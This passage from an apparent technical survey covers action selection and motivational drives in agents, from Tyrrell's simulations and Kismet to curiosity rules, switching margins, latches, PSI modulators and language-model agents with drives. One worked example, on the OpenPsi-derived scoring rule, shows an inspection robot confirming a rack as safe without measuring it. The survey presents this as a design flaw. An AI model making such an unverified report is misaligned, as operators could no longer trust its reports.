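Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated environment to test how rules perform when an animal has to balance many needs over time, which a table with one decision cannot show. The animal had to find food and water, control its temperature, avoid predators, keep clean and keep track of its position. Tyrrell left learning out, so he compared only ways of choosing actions, not ways of acquiring action values. The mechanisms he tested included a drive model, Lorenz's hydraulic model and Pattie Maes's *spreading activation* network, in which linked behaviours excite and inhibit one another.

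Tyrrell drew up a list of requirements from this work. One is that an agent should decide only at the level of actions it can physically carry out. His opening example helps explain why. An animal can go west to a food source with a value of 0.8, or east to a food source and a water source worth 0.6 each. If the animal first settles on hunger as its leading need, it goes west. If it compares complete actions, it can count both needs served by going east, for a combined value of 1.2. Tyrrell also requires the mechanism to represent stimuli as real-valued numbers, which preserves differences in strength that a yes-or-no signal would discard.

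A different weakness of Lorenz's model is that built-up pressure can force out a behaviour that serves no purpose in the current situation. Humphrys reports that Tyrrell argued designers should treat this as a flaw, though some real animals seem to behave that way. The inspection robot would have the same flaw if its confusion signal rose with time alone, because it would eventually stop to measure a rack whose readings were normal.

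In *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994), Tyrrell examined the flaws in Maes's network and their computational causes. Humphrys describes one problem Tyrrell found. Suppose an "explore" behaviour receives 0.5 units of excitation from hunger and 0.5 from thirst. A total of 1 is reasonable because exploring serves two needs. But if both halves come from hunger, because exploring could lead to food by two routes, the total should be 0.5. The behaviour receives 1 in both cases, and the information available locally does not distinguish them.

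Tyrrell claimed that his new mechanism avoided the shortcomings of the others, but he also designed the test, so later work by other researchers in the same environment is valuable. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, Bryson reports that a reactive system organised as a hierarchy outperformed fully parallel systems there. This seems to conflict with Humphrys's result, in which hand-written priorities scored less than half as much as the best competing modules. But Humphrys's program used one fixed ranking, with fire above people and people above dirt, and his world was different, so the two results do not support a general conclusion about hierarchies. For the inspection robot, they are a reason to test a simple priority list alongside the more elaborate rules before rejecting it.

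### Drives and emotions in Kismet

Kismet, a robotic head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spreads arbitration across a network. In *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, Breazeal and Scassellati describe how it regulates its contact with a person. Each drive, emotion, behaviour and facial expression is a separate process with an activation level:

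activation = sum of (input × weight) + bias

Positive weights excite a process and negative weights inhibit it. The process becomes active when its activation passes a threshold. In the inspection robot, for example, a recharging process might receive 0.7 from a low battery, 0.2 from a visible dock and −0.3 from an active exploration process. With no bias, its activation would be 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5.

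Each of Kismet's drives has a preferred range and grows stronger over time without stimulation. A large positive value means too little stimulation, and a large negative value means too much. Each drive influences what the robot does by passing more activation to some behaviours than to others. It also passes activation to the emotion processes, which shape the robot's facial expression. The expression prompts the person to engage more, ease off or carry on, so the person helps to meet the drives. This suits a social robot, but a warehouse robot designed this way would depend on someone watching it.

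Under the activation formula, two incompatible processes can both pass their thresholds, so the designer needs strong enough inhibition between them or a separate rule for choosing one. The scale problem also applies to the weights, because doubling a drive's output has the same effect as doubling all the weights attached to it. Four processes that all influence one another have 12 connections to set. Humphrys criticised much of the earlier work on action selection for needing this kind of hand-tuning, and he used reinforcement learning to avoid some of it.

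### Choosing between reward and curiosity

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose a rule for choosing between only two motives. The dilemma in their title is whether to use the best known option or try others that might turn out better. Their agent has one policy for collecting reward and another for collecting information, and it follows whichever has the higher expected value. If the values are equal, it seeks reward.

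An agent seldom knows these expected values in advance, so the researchers tested a simpler version that compares the most recent payoffs:

seek reward if last reward ≥ last information gain − η; otherwise explore

Peterson and Verstynen call η the boredom threshold. It stops the agent from pursuing very small amounts of information. If the last information gain was 0.25, the last reward was 0.2 and η is 0.1, the agent seeks reward, because 0.2 is more than the information gain minus η, which is 0.15. With η at 0, it would explore. They cannot yet derive the best threshold for a given environment, so a designer has to tune it.

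The paper proves that the full rule is optimal, but for a modified problem. In the usual dilemma, exploration matters because it leads to more reward later. The modified problem treats information as valuable in itself and counts only the larger of the two payoffs at each step. The paper acknowledges that this replaces a problem that cannot be solved with a related one that can. The new objective also gives no credit for serving both motives at once. An action that yields 5 of reward and 5 of information counts as 5, so it loses to an action that yields 6 of reward and no information. An agent that added the values would choose the first action, because it totals 10 and the second totals 6.

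The comparison also relies on Peterson and Verstynen's hypothesis of equal importance, a conjecture that reward and information matter equally for survival. Even if that is right, it does not determine how many points of reward equal one unit of information. For example, an information gain of 0.25 with natural logarithms is 0.36 with logarithms to base 2. If the last reward was 0.3 and η is 0, the agent seeks reward when the gain is measured with natural logarithms and explores when it is measured with base 2.

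Peterson and Verstynen tested the rule in simulations, comparing eight agents on tasks that involve repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The agent using the rule matched or beat the others overall, but most of its gains were small. The exception was a task with ten options in which the best one at first looked worse than the rest. Agents that explored for the sake of reward did little better than chance there, while curiosity kept the new agent from giving up on the best option too soon. The new agent was also less sensitive to badly chosen settings when the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations. In a separate foraging task on a grid, it reached the maximum reward sooner than an agent that combined reward and curiosity into one value.

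None of these tasks included a battery or any other need that could end the run if unmet. The simpler rule ignores the agent's current state, so low charge affects its choice only if it has already changed the last reward. An inspection robot at 3 per cent charge that had just learned a great deal from one rack could set off for the next aisle. It would need a separate rule to send it back to the dock.

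## Preventing constant switching and setting the balance

An agent can choose a reasonable action at every step and still waste most of its time traveling between activities, which meets none of its needs. This is especially likely if the agent always acts to reduce its largest deficit.

### Why serving the largest deficit can fail

In an invented example, an animal finds food in one place and water in another, 4 steps apart. Its food and water deficits each grow by 1 at every step. A bite or a drink takes one step and removes 6 from the matching deficit. The animal starts beside the food with a food deficit of 11 and a water deficit of 10.

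The animal takes one bite, which leaves the food deficit at 11 + 1 − 6 = 6 and the water deficit at 11. Thirst is now greater, so it walks to the water and arrives with a food deficit of 10 and a water deficit of 15. One drink lowers the water deficit to 10 while the food deficit rises to 11, so it walks back. Each visit and the walk that follows take 5 steps and add 10 to the total deficit, but the one helping it takes per visit removes only 6. The total therefore rises by 4 each time, and the animal eventually dies with plenty of food and water in reach.

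A *switching margin* is the amount by which a rival drive must exceed the current one before it takes control. With a margin of 8, the animal takes two bites on its first visit and four helpings on every later one:

| | No margin: food, water (total) | Margin of 8: food, water (total) |
|---|---|---|
| Start, beside the food | 11, 10 (21) | 11, 10 (21) |
| Arrives at the water | 10, 15 (25) | 5, 16 (21) |
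| Returns to the food | 15, 14 (29) | 13, 0 (13) |
| Returns to the water | 14, 19 (33) | −3, 8 (5) |

A negative deficit here means the animal has stored a surplus. If it takes h helpings per visit, a trip lasts 4 + h steps and changes the total deficit by 2 × (4 + h) − 6h, or 8 − 4h. With two helpings the total stays the same, and with four it falls by 8 per trip. A margin of 3 would lead the animal to take two helpings per visit, and a margin of 6 would lead it to take three.

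The total cannot keep falling forever if the animal has nowhere to store a surplus. If the animal leaves as soon as its current deficit reaches 0, it settles into taking three helpings per visit and arrives each time with a total of 15.

A margin that works in a small test world may be too small in a larger one. If the food and water were 8 steps apart, the animal would need four helpings per visit to break even. If it had four needs, each 4 steps from the next, it would have to take eight helpings per visit, because the neglected deficits would grow faster.

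### The cost of too large a margin

Too much persistence can be as dangerous as too little. Suppose a deficit of 17 is fatal. Without a margin, the animal dies on its third walk. With a margin of 8, its highest deficit is 16, so it survives. With a margin of 20, it takes four bites before leaving the food, although the third takes it past its set point. When it leaves, its water deficit is 14, and it dies of thirst one step short of the water.

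A designer can limit this risk with an override that ignores the margin when a neglected need becomes urgent. If the animal left the food as soon as its water deficit reached 12, it would arrive at the water with a deficit of 16, even with a margin of 20. The override has to trigger early enough to allow for the deficit that builds up on the journey, just as the inspection robot has to head for its dock with enough charge to get there.

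A margin is a simple substitute for knowing what the agent loses by switching. An agent that has learned accurate action values needs a smaller margin, because the value of walking to the water already reflects the delay before the first drink. It may still need a small one if its measurements are noisy, because noise could otherwise reverse the order of two drives at 5.0 and 5.1 at every step.

### The selection threshold in PSI and MicroPsi

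Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist, included a switching margin in his PSI theory, a computational account of how needs, emotion and thought work together. Joscha Bach built the MicroPsi architecture on this theory and explained both in *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). PSI includes bodily needs, such as energy and water, and psychological needs, such as certainty, competence and contact with others.

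In PSI, a deficit produces an urge, and the agent looks for a goal that would satisfy it. The strength of the resulting motive depends on the urge and the agent's estimate of its chance of success. In simplified form, an urge of 8 with a 50 per cent chance of success gives a motive of strength 4. The strongest motive takes control, and the agent adds a bonus, called the *selection threshold*, to its strength while it stays in control.

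The bonus works like a switching margin. Suppose the inspection robot is repeating a measurement, and that motive has a strength of 5 plus a selection threshold of 3. Recharging, at 7, cannot interrupt because the current motive counts as 8. When recharging reaches 9, it takes over and counts as 12, so a slightly stranger reading from the rack will not make the robot turn back on its way to the dock.

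Considering the chance of success when choosing a goal stops an agent from pursuing one it cannot reach, but it can also make the agent neglect an urgent need. If the robot has failed to dock several times, its estimated chance of docking may fall so low that it explores instead while the battery drains. A designer should therefore have the agent call the operator when it repeatedly fails to meet a critical need.

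### Bryson's latches and lasting states

A *latch* makes a drive persist by comparing its level with two thresholds of its own rather than with the levels of other drives. In *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, Bryson (2008) explains that a drive begins to influence behaviour when its level rises above the upper threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. Between the two, a stored true-or-false value records whether the drive is active. Bryson and Tanguy (2010) point out in *Simplifying the Design of Human-Like Behaviour* that an agent with a single threshold would eat until its hunger was just below it, stop, and soon start again.

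The animal in the example could use a latch that starts a drive when its deficit exceeds 10 and ends it when the deficit falls below 2. After the first few visits, the animal would take three helpings at each place, and neither drive would be active for 4 of every 18 steps. It could do something else during those steps, as long as it stayed nearby.

Bryson's agents follow a plan with their main goals at the top level, which the program checks many times a second. Below that level, it checks only the part of the plan that serves the current goal, so the agent can respond to danger without reconsidering every detail of what it is doing. An earlier version of the design also limited how often each goal could run. One robot checked its sensors seven times a second and decided every two minutes whether to speak. Bryson found such frequencies hard to set for any activity longer than a single act,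 which is one reason she turned to drives with levels that change over time.

Bryson calls these levels *durative state*, because they last longer than a momentary reaction but not as long as something the agent has learned. She modeled them on the body's chemistry. Hormones act over minutes or longer, while the electrical activity of nerve cells changes within tens of milliseconds. She argues that animals kept the slower system because it stops them from dithering between goals.

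Drives and emotions can share the same representation, with their timing reversed. A drive such as hunger builds slowly and drops quickly when the agent eats, while an emotion rises quickly after an event and then fades slowly. If the inspection robot's confusion faded over ten minutes, the robot could answer a short request from its operator and still return to the puzzling rack.

Bryson and Tanguy also describe a more elaborate system, which gives a virtual character's face brief reactions, longer emotions and slow-changing moods. In one demonstration, the character received three pieces of good news followed by three pieces of bad news. It showed anger at all of the bad news when it was in a negative mood, but none when it was in a positive mood, partly because the happiness from the good news had not yet worn off. The system needs a lot of hand-tuning, so they use latches for the simpler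 job of choosing between goals.

### When persistence outlasts its purpose

A strict latch can make an agent finish a job that is no longer worth finishing. In Bryson's simulations of primates, a monkey that needed only five more seconds of grooming to be satisfied could lose its partner and spend five minutes pursuing another.

Her remedy, *flexible latching*, makes the agent compare its drives again when something outside interrupts it. Suppose the inspection robot starts charging at 25 per cent and stops at 80. If a worker moves it off the dock at 75 per cent, a strict latch sends it back across the warehouse for the last 5 percentage points, while a flexible latch lets it resume its patrol.

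Bryson and Tanguy report a test of this idea by Rohlfshagen and Bryson, in which simulated agents had to eat, drink, groom and explore. Eating and drinking took priority, so the researchers measured efficiency by the time left for grooming and exploring. Agents with either kind of latch were always more efficient than agents without one. Interruptions made strict latching much less efficient, and flexible latching reduced that loss. This is good evidence for latches in worlds where travel takes time, though the method's inventors designed the simulations.

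The agent also has to recognise an interruption. A programmer can list the likely ones, such as a partner leaving or food running out. Alternatively, the agent can detect that it is again preparing for an activity it had already begun. The second method catches unforeseen interruptions, but it adds a check to almost every action. Bryson and Tanguy fixed their thresholds when they designed the agents, although they note that an animal's thresholds shift with the effort needed to change activity. In the food and water example, that effort depends on the length of the walk.

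### Arousal and resolution as modulators

In PSI, the selection threshold is a modulator, not a drive, because raising it makes the agent more persistent in whatever it is doing, and lowering it makes the agent more willing to take opportunities.

Two other modulators in PSI are *arousal* and *resolution level*. Arousal rises when the agent's needs become pressing, and it prepares the agent to act. As arousal rises, the resolution level falls, so the agent compares fewer features before deciding what an object is and considers fewer alternatives before choosing a plan. This makes the agent faster but more error-prone.

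Low battery could therefore act as a drive that pushes the inspection robot towards the dock and, through arousal, change how it gets there. With plenty of charge, the robot might compare eight routes and inspect each aisle for obstacles. As charge runs low, it might compare only two and inspect less carefully, which saves time but makes it more likely to mistake a blocked aisle for a clear one. A designer can exempt safety checks, such as collision detection, from this loss of detail.

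Dörner and Bach describe emotions as characteristic patterns of modulator settings combined with the agent's needs and goals. In anger, for example, arousal and the selection threshold are high and the resolution level is low, so the agent acts quickly, perceives coarsely and is hard to distract. The theory explains how one signal can affect many kinds of behaviour at once. These broad effects also make faults harder to trace, because a change in arousal can alter a decision through perception, planning and persistence together.

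### Stress, curiosity and confidence as learning settings

Modulators in PSI change how an agent thinks and acts, while those in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) change how it learns. EILS adds three signals to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Signal | What it measures | What it changes |
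|---|---|---|
| Stress | Recent rewards that were worse than expected | Raises the learning rate |
| Curiosity | Recent errors in predicting the next state | Lowers the bonus for random action |
| Confidence | How steady the agent's value estimates have been over 50 steps | Reduces the permitted size of an update |

The learning rate is:

learning rate = base rate × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

Stress is a running average that counts disappointments in full and good surprises as zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so stress can multiply the learning rate by up to 6. A stress of 0.5 multiplies it by about 3.3.

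That asymmetry causes trouble when rewards are random. Suppose the inspection robot's rewards are equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below what it expects. Its estimate is correct on average and it has nothing left to learn, yet stress settles around 0.5 and the learning rate more than triples. Tiwari acknowledges that an agent whose stress signal is too sensitive could mistake noise for a change in its surroundings.

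The confidence formula, 1 / (1 + the variance of recent value estimates), gives high confidence whenever the estimates are steady, even if the robot is failing. A robot stuck in a corner, with every value estimate close to zero, would have a confidence close to 1, so the framework would restrict its updates when it most needed to change.

### Whether the paper measured its gains

Tiwari's abstract presents better performance as a hypothesis, but the paper reports measurements for two of its three tasks, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. In one task, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and after 500 episodes gravity roughly triples and the pole's mass doubles. In the other, the agent searches a 20 × 20 maze with a single reward.

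| Agent | Success in the maze | Success with the pole | Episodes to recover from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.4% | 18.6% | Did not recover |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 55.2% | 25.1% | More than 800 |
| EILS | 88.7% | 76.5% | 45 |

The pole result is weaker than it looks. By the time gravity changed, the plain PPO agent's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001, while stress raised the EILS agent's to about 0.0018, 180 times as high. A fairer test would include a PPO agent with a constant, higher learning rate. Tiwari also tested EILS without the stress effect, which by the formula should keep the learning rate at its base of 0.0003, and reports that this version failed. That suggests the increase mattered, but Tiwari gives no figures for this version and does not show that the increase had to come from a stress signal.

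The figure of more than 800 episodes is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes runs of 1,000 episodes with the change at episode 500. Stress did not return to normal after the agent recovered. It stayed at its limit, near 4, so it no longer regulated the learning rate, which remained at almost six times its base value.

The paper's explanation of curiosity contradicts its formula. Under the formula, the agent acts more randomly as its prediction errors fall, because low curiosity means boredom. But Tiwari attributes the maze result to randomness decreasing once the agent has learned a region. A designer trying to reproduce the result would have to guess which version the program used. Tiwari also reports no result for the remaining task, in which the rewards for two keys swap. The paper therefore supports the idea that raising the learning rate after a sudden change can help,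 but not the claim that its three signals work together as described.

### Ways to set the balance

Margins and latches determine how long a drive stays in control. The designer also has to settle how much influence each drive should have over a whole patrol, and there are several ways to do so:

| Method | What the designer supplies | What changes the balance during use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | A priority for each need | The current deficits |
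| Target distribution | How often each kind of experience should occur | The gap between recent experience and the target |
| Learned selector | A measure of success or reliability | How well each option has done recently |
| Constrained optimisation | A task reward that curiosity must not reduce | Whether the agent falls behind one that seeks only the task reward |

### Weights set by hand

*Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) calculates the motivation for each need by multiplying its long-term priority by its current level of dissatisfaction. If energy has a priority of 3 and a dissatisfaction of 0.4, its motivation is 1.2. Curiosity, with a priority of 1 and a dissatisfaction of 0.9, has a weaker motivation of 0.9. The priorities stay constant in the short term and act as the agent's personality. An engineer can read them directly and predict the effect of changing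 one.

Giving competing drives equal weight can slow or prevent learning. Kolonin and Krykov trained an agent to play ping-pong against a wall, with separate needs for gaining positive feedback, avoiding negative feedback, encountering novelty and predicting what happens. When they weighted the two kinds of feedback equally, the agent learned more slowly, and under some conditions it never learned to play. They explain that punishment for missing the ball discouraged the agent from trying new strategies. When positive feedback had priority, the agent learned under every condition they tested. They describe the experiment as minimal and report this comparison without figures, so it supports testing unequal weights but doesn't show which values to use.

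The same thing could happen in the warehouse if a failed attempt to dock reduced the robot's reward by as much as a successful one increased it. An untrained robot that failed nine times in ten would then learn to avoid the dock.

### A target distribution of experiences

A designer may find it easier to say how the agent should spend its time than to choose weights. In *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, Gros (2021) proposes a model in which the agent labels each finished activity as satisfying, challenging or boring. The designer specifies how often each label should occur, and Gros calls this target the agent's *character*. The agent adjusts how often it chooses each activity so that the actual frequencies of the labels match its character as closely as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

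Suppose the inspection robot finds 10 per cent of its visits to familiar aisles challenging and 60 per cent of its visits to new ones, and its character sets a target of 25 per cent challenging visits overall. It should choose new aisles 30 per cent of the time, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25. If the target were 80 per cent, the closest it could get would be 60 per cent, by visiting only new aisles.

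Random choice can still produce a long run of boring visits, so Gros adds a drive equal to the target frequency of an experience minus its recent frequency. If the target for challenging visits is 0.25 and only one of the robot's last ten visits was challenging, the drive for challenge is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and the robot can respond by choosing a new aisle. Like a need with a set point, the drive falls as challenging visits become more common, so no single kind of experience can dominate.

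The labels do not depend on the content of the activity. In Gros's examples, a game counts as boring if the agent's estimated chance of winning stays high throughout, say above 70 per cent, whether the game is chess or Go. A designer can add a new activity without writing new drives for it, as long as the agent can label it.

The model largely leaves out urgency. A robot could match its character perfectly over a month and still run out of charge on the first day. Gros suggests treating the desire for reward as another kind of experience with its own target frequency, but that frequency does not specify when the robot must recharge. He gives equations but no experiment, and writes that detailed tests have yet to be developed. The model may suit choices between optional activities once a separate rule has handled recharging.

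### Learned selectors

An agent can also learn the balance from its results. Agent57, built by Badia and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), learned how much weight to give curiosity when playing a benchmark of 57 Atari games. No fixed weight suited every game, because some reward the player often and others require long exploration before the first reward. Agent57 was the first reinforcement-learning agent to exceed the benchmark's human score in all 57 games.

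Agent57 learns separate action values for the game's score and for its intrinsic reward, then adds them after multiplying the intrinsic value by a weight. Each of its 32 settings pairs a weight with a discount factor. At the start of each episode, a selector picks a setting. It favours settings that have recently led to high game scores, but still tries the others in case the best one has changed. Agent57 keeps the same setting for the whole episode, whereas the Arbi-Q arbiter ("Rules for choosing one action") chooses a module at every step.

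In the warehouse, the selector could choose a curiosity weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 before each patrol and record how many racks the robot scanned. The selector might favour 0.3 while the building was unfamiliar and 0 later. The method needs a reliable score and many attempts. Agent57 used tens of billions of frames of play and could lose a game without lasting harm, but a robot that tried an unsuitable setting could run out of battery in a distant aisle.

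In *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, Jang and Kim (2025) trained five versions of the deep Q-network together. They weighted the versions' action values by recent errors instead of scores, giving more weight to the versions with the smallest errors. They tested the agent on 26 Atari games in which the goal or the amount of randomness changed every 200,000 steps, and it outperformed all three alternatives in 15 of them.

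The selector may have contributed little to the agent's performance. When Jang and Kim replaced it with random selection among the same trained networks, the agent performed similarly. They conclude that much of the gain came from training a diverse set of networks, though in their introduction they call arbitration the key factor. In a separate check, the selector placed the network that did best when trained alone in its top two for reliability 51 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for a shuffled ranking. The error signal therefore carried only a little information about which network to trust.

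Their method also chooses between learners that pursue the same reward, so using it for drives would be risky. Suppose the energy module has an error of 0.1 and the curiosity module an error of 0.5. With the formula's temperature, which controls how strongly errors affect the weights, set to a plausible 0.2, the energy module would get 88 per cent of the weight even with a full battery, because charging is easy to predict. The weights would also depend on the scale of the rewards. Tripling a module's rewards multiplies its squared errors by nine, so the module would lose influence.

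### Curiosity under a constraint

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) note that curiosity helps agents in games where rewards are hard to find, but distracts them in easier games, where they score lower than agents without curiosity. Their method lets an agent seek intrinsic reward on the condition that it does as well at the task as an agent that seeks only the task reward.

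The program trains two policies. One seeks only the task reward, and the other seeks a mixture:

mixed reward = (1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

It compares how well the two policies do at the task and adjusts α, raising it to give the task more weight when the mixed policy falls behind and lowering it to give curiosity more influence when the mixed policy is ahead.

Suppose the task-only policy scans 20 racks per patrol and the mixed policy scans 14, with α at 0.5. If the program raises α by 0.05 for each rack the mixed policy falls short, α becomes 0.8, and the weight on the task rises from 1.5 to 1.8. If the robot later finds a shorter route by exploring and the mixed policy scans 23 racks, α falls to 0.65. The designer does not have to guess the weight for curiosity in advance, and the weight can change as the robot learns the building.

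Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games and reported consistent gains over using a fixed balance. The method gives the designer a clearer condition to check than Agent57's selector does, which is that curiosity should not reduce the agent's task reward. It meets this condition only approximately, because it estimates both policies' performance from limited experience and α takes time to adjust. Early in training, the task-only policy may also perform so poorly that matching it means little.

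The constraint protects task performance but does not limit how often the battery runs out. If the task-only robot runs out of battery on one patrol in fifty, the curious robot can do the same and still satisfy the constraint. A designer who cannot accept that needs a separate limit on how often this may happen, or a rule that takes control before the battery runs out. "Testing and proving limits on behaviour" covers how to check such limits.

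## Adding drives to agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In an agent built on one, the model receives a *prompt* describing the situation and outputs an action in words. It does not keep separate action values for energy and curiosity, so the arbitration rules have no values to combine. A designer who wants the inspection robot's battery level to affect its actions has to put it into the prompt, into a separate program that ranks or permits actions, or into the model's training.

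| Where the drive sits | What the design guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The words reach the model | The model ignores them, or treats "battery low" as a reason to finish the scan quickly |
| A program that ranks actions | The signal changes the scores | The model never proposes recharging, or supplies poor estimates for the program to rank |
| A program that permits actions | A forbidden action does not happen, if every command passes through the program | The model chooses badly among the permitted actions |
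| Training | The signal influenced the model's past updates | The model behaves differently in situations unlike its training |

Describing a drive to the model in text is the easiest option, but the effects are hard to interpret. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), a program tracks simulated hormones for each agent. When cortisol passes a threshold, the program sends the model a message that it feels guilty, followed by "I have an impulse to rectify my mistake." The message both reports a feeling and suggests an action, so the suggestion alone could change the agent's behaviour.

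Training has a different weakness. Suppose a designer rewards the model for docking whenever the battery is below 20 per cent. If the prompt doesn't state the current charge, the model can learn only a general tendency to dock.

### Desires in the prompt

*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), an early system of this kind, gave simulated characters needs such as hunger and energy, which changed their daily activities and conversations. *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then let desires determine the tasks themselves. Its agent, D2A, has 11 desires, each scored from 0 to 10, and the levels decay over time. A program turns the levels into text, and the language model proposes and selects activities to satisfy the desires. The levels persist regardless of what the model writes, but their influence on each choice depends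 on how the model interprets the text.

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared D2A with the agent designs ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob. Each design plans in its own way, so a difference in performance could come from the planning method rather than the changing desires.

A rival team later included D2A in a larger comparison. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, gave each system 30 household goals, such as preparing dinner, and ran each goal five times. A language model scored the resulting behaviour from 0 to 100. The table includes the team's own system, GEMS, and an older one called ACTOR:

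| System | Naturalness | Coherence | Fit with personality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 63.7 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 72.0 |
| ACTOR | 47.8 | 86.2 | 77.6 | 70.5 |
| ACTOR with GEMS's list of habits | 52.8 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 72.3 |
| GEMS | 90.3 | 90.0 | 84.4 | 88.2 |

The comparison provides little information about D2A's desires because the researchers supplied the goals, whereas D2A is meant to find its own tasks by consulting its desires.

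### A direct comparison of text and arithmetic

GEMS itself provides better evidence about where to put a signal. It considers actions that serve the current goal alongside habits that the surroundings trigger, and a program ranks them:

score = w × goal value + (1 − w) × habit strength

w = ρ × (1 − F)

The constant ρ is the agent's usual preference for pursuing goals. F is a modulator between 0 and 1 that rises with stress, depletion and mental load, shifting control towards habits.

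Suppose the inspection robot can either go to a rack the operator has reported, which has a goal value of 0.8 and no habit strength, or follow its usual route, which has a goal value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.6. With ρ at 0.6 and F at 0.1, the reported rack scores 0.43 and the usual route 0.38, so the robot goes to the rack. If F rises to 0.5, the rack scores 0.24 and the usual route 0.48, so the robot follows its usual route.

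Bao and colleagues ran GEMS with and without the formula F. In both versions, the model received written stress scores as part of the state. Without F, habits made up 35.8 per cent of actions in the normal condition and only 36.6 per cent when stress, depletion or mental load started high. With F, the share rose from 40.9 to 53.1 per cent. F was bound to favour habits under stress, so the result confirms that the mechanism works but does not show that people behave this way.

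Adding F also raised the mean quality score from 79.5 to 85.7. Part of that gain may have come from more habits overall, since their share rose even in the normal condition. A comparison with a constant F of the same average size would have tested this. The stress scores are also less reliable than a battery gauge, because a language model updates them after every action.

In a study with 94 participants, people found the complete GEMS system fairly convincing. They judged its behaviour more human-like than real human behaviour in 43.4 per cent of comparisons of written activities and 46.3 per cent of comparisons of movement videos. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, both figures would have been about 50 per cent.

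### The conversational architecture derived from OpenPsi

OpenPsi is a line of software based on Dörner's PSI theory. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt it for agents that act mainly through conversation. They replace bodily needs with competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Each need has a target range, so the agent should stop comforting a user once it has met its need to nurture. The pressure from a need is:

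urge = importance × f(target − present level)

The function f can make large gaps disproportionately urgent. Mikeda and Goertzel subtract what they call a deficit from the target, but the formula works only if that quantity is the present level. Otherwise the urge would weaken as the need grew worse.

A program then computes six modulators from the needs and urges:

| Modulator | What it controls |
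|---|---|
| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant the agent's outlook is |
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act |
| Dominance | Whether to approach or avoid |
| Resolution level | How much detail to consider |
| Focus | How firmly to keep to the current goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to the agent's own reflection |

The agent appraises the user's message only after setting these. It labels the situation, for example as distress, identifies the needs involved and attributes a cause. The same message can therefore produce a different appraisal when arousal is high. The architecture also separates feelings, which label the agent's condition before it acts, from emotions, which label how an action turned out and feed into learning.

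The agent chooses among actions such as clarifying, empathising, searching and staying silent, and the language model then puts the choice into words. To score an action, the program takes the geometric mean of the considerations in favour of the action for each goal, multiplies it by the goal's weight and by (1 − objection) for every objection, then adds the results for all the goals.

Mikeda and Goertzel intend a strong objection to work almost like a veto, but in their formula an objection lowers only the score for its own goal. Suppose the operator asks the inspection robot to confirm that a rack is safe, and the robot has not measured it. Confirming at once scores 0.9 for competence and 0 for legitimacy, because of an objection of 1. Asking for time to measure scores 0.4 for each goal. With equal weights, the robot confirms at once, because confirming totals 0.9 and asking totals 0.8.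 A real veto would remove the action before scoring, like the floor on energy values in "Rules for choosing one action".

That score comes from slow deliberation, which the agent blends with a fast response to its most urgent need. Urgency and arousal give the fast response more weight, while ambiguity and risk give it less. If the fast response favours empathising by 0.7 to 0.3 and deliberation favours clarifying by 0.8 to 0.2, weighting them equally favours clarifying by 0.55 to 0.45. Giving the fast response 80 per cent of the weight favours empathising by 0.60 to 0.40.

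An outer governor, taken from a framework called MetaMo, limits how quickly the agent's motivational state changes:

next state = (1 − α) × present state + α × proposed state

A goal of preserving the agent's identity lowers α, and a goal of growth raises it. With α at 0.25, arousal that starts at 0.2 and has a target of 0.8 reaches only 0.35 after one turn and 0.61 after four. This gradual change prevents mood swings but slows the response to a real emergency.

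MetaMo also requires that small differences between states shrink over time, apart from a fixed allowance. Blending does not ensure this. If two states 0.1 apart lead to proposed states 0.3 apart, blending with the same α leaves them 0.15 apart. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematical link between their scoring rule and this guarantee.

The program can fully enforce silence by sending nothing, but it has less control over an action such as empathising, because the model might still write a cold reply. If the model also judges the user's distress or the success of a reply, it influences the needs that are supposed to direct it.

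Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments, but they give worked examples of what the design should do. In one, the agent responds to a distressed student by empathising and then guiding the student's breathing. In another, it responds to a vague request for research on sleep by asking a clarifying question. They also criticise D2A for putting its desires in the prompt as text instead of grounding them in lasting deficits. The criticism about text is fair, although D2A does keep numerical levels from one step to the next.

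### A mood with momentum

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built and ran a simpler controller. It keeps three numbers outside the model: valence, arousal and dominance. After every turn, a word-based sentiment analyser rates the conversation, and the program updates the numbers and writes them into the next prompt. For valence, the rule is:

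new speed = μ × old speed + (1 − μ) × (latest reading − present valence)

new valence = present valence + new speed

A larger μ gives the mood more momentum. With μ at 0.8 and four readings of −1 in a row, valence falls from 0 to −0.20, then to −0.52, −0.87 and −1.18. The final value is lower than any of the readings, so momentum can exaggerate a mood as well as smooth it.

Subaharan ran a fixed 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. *Hysteresis* measures the gap between valence as it falls and as it recovers.

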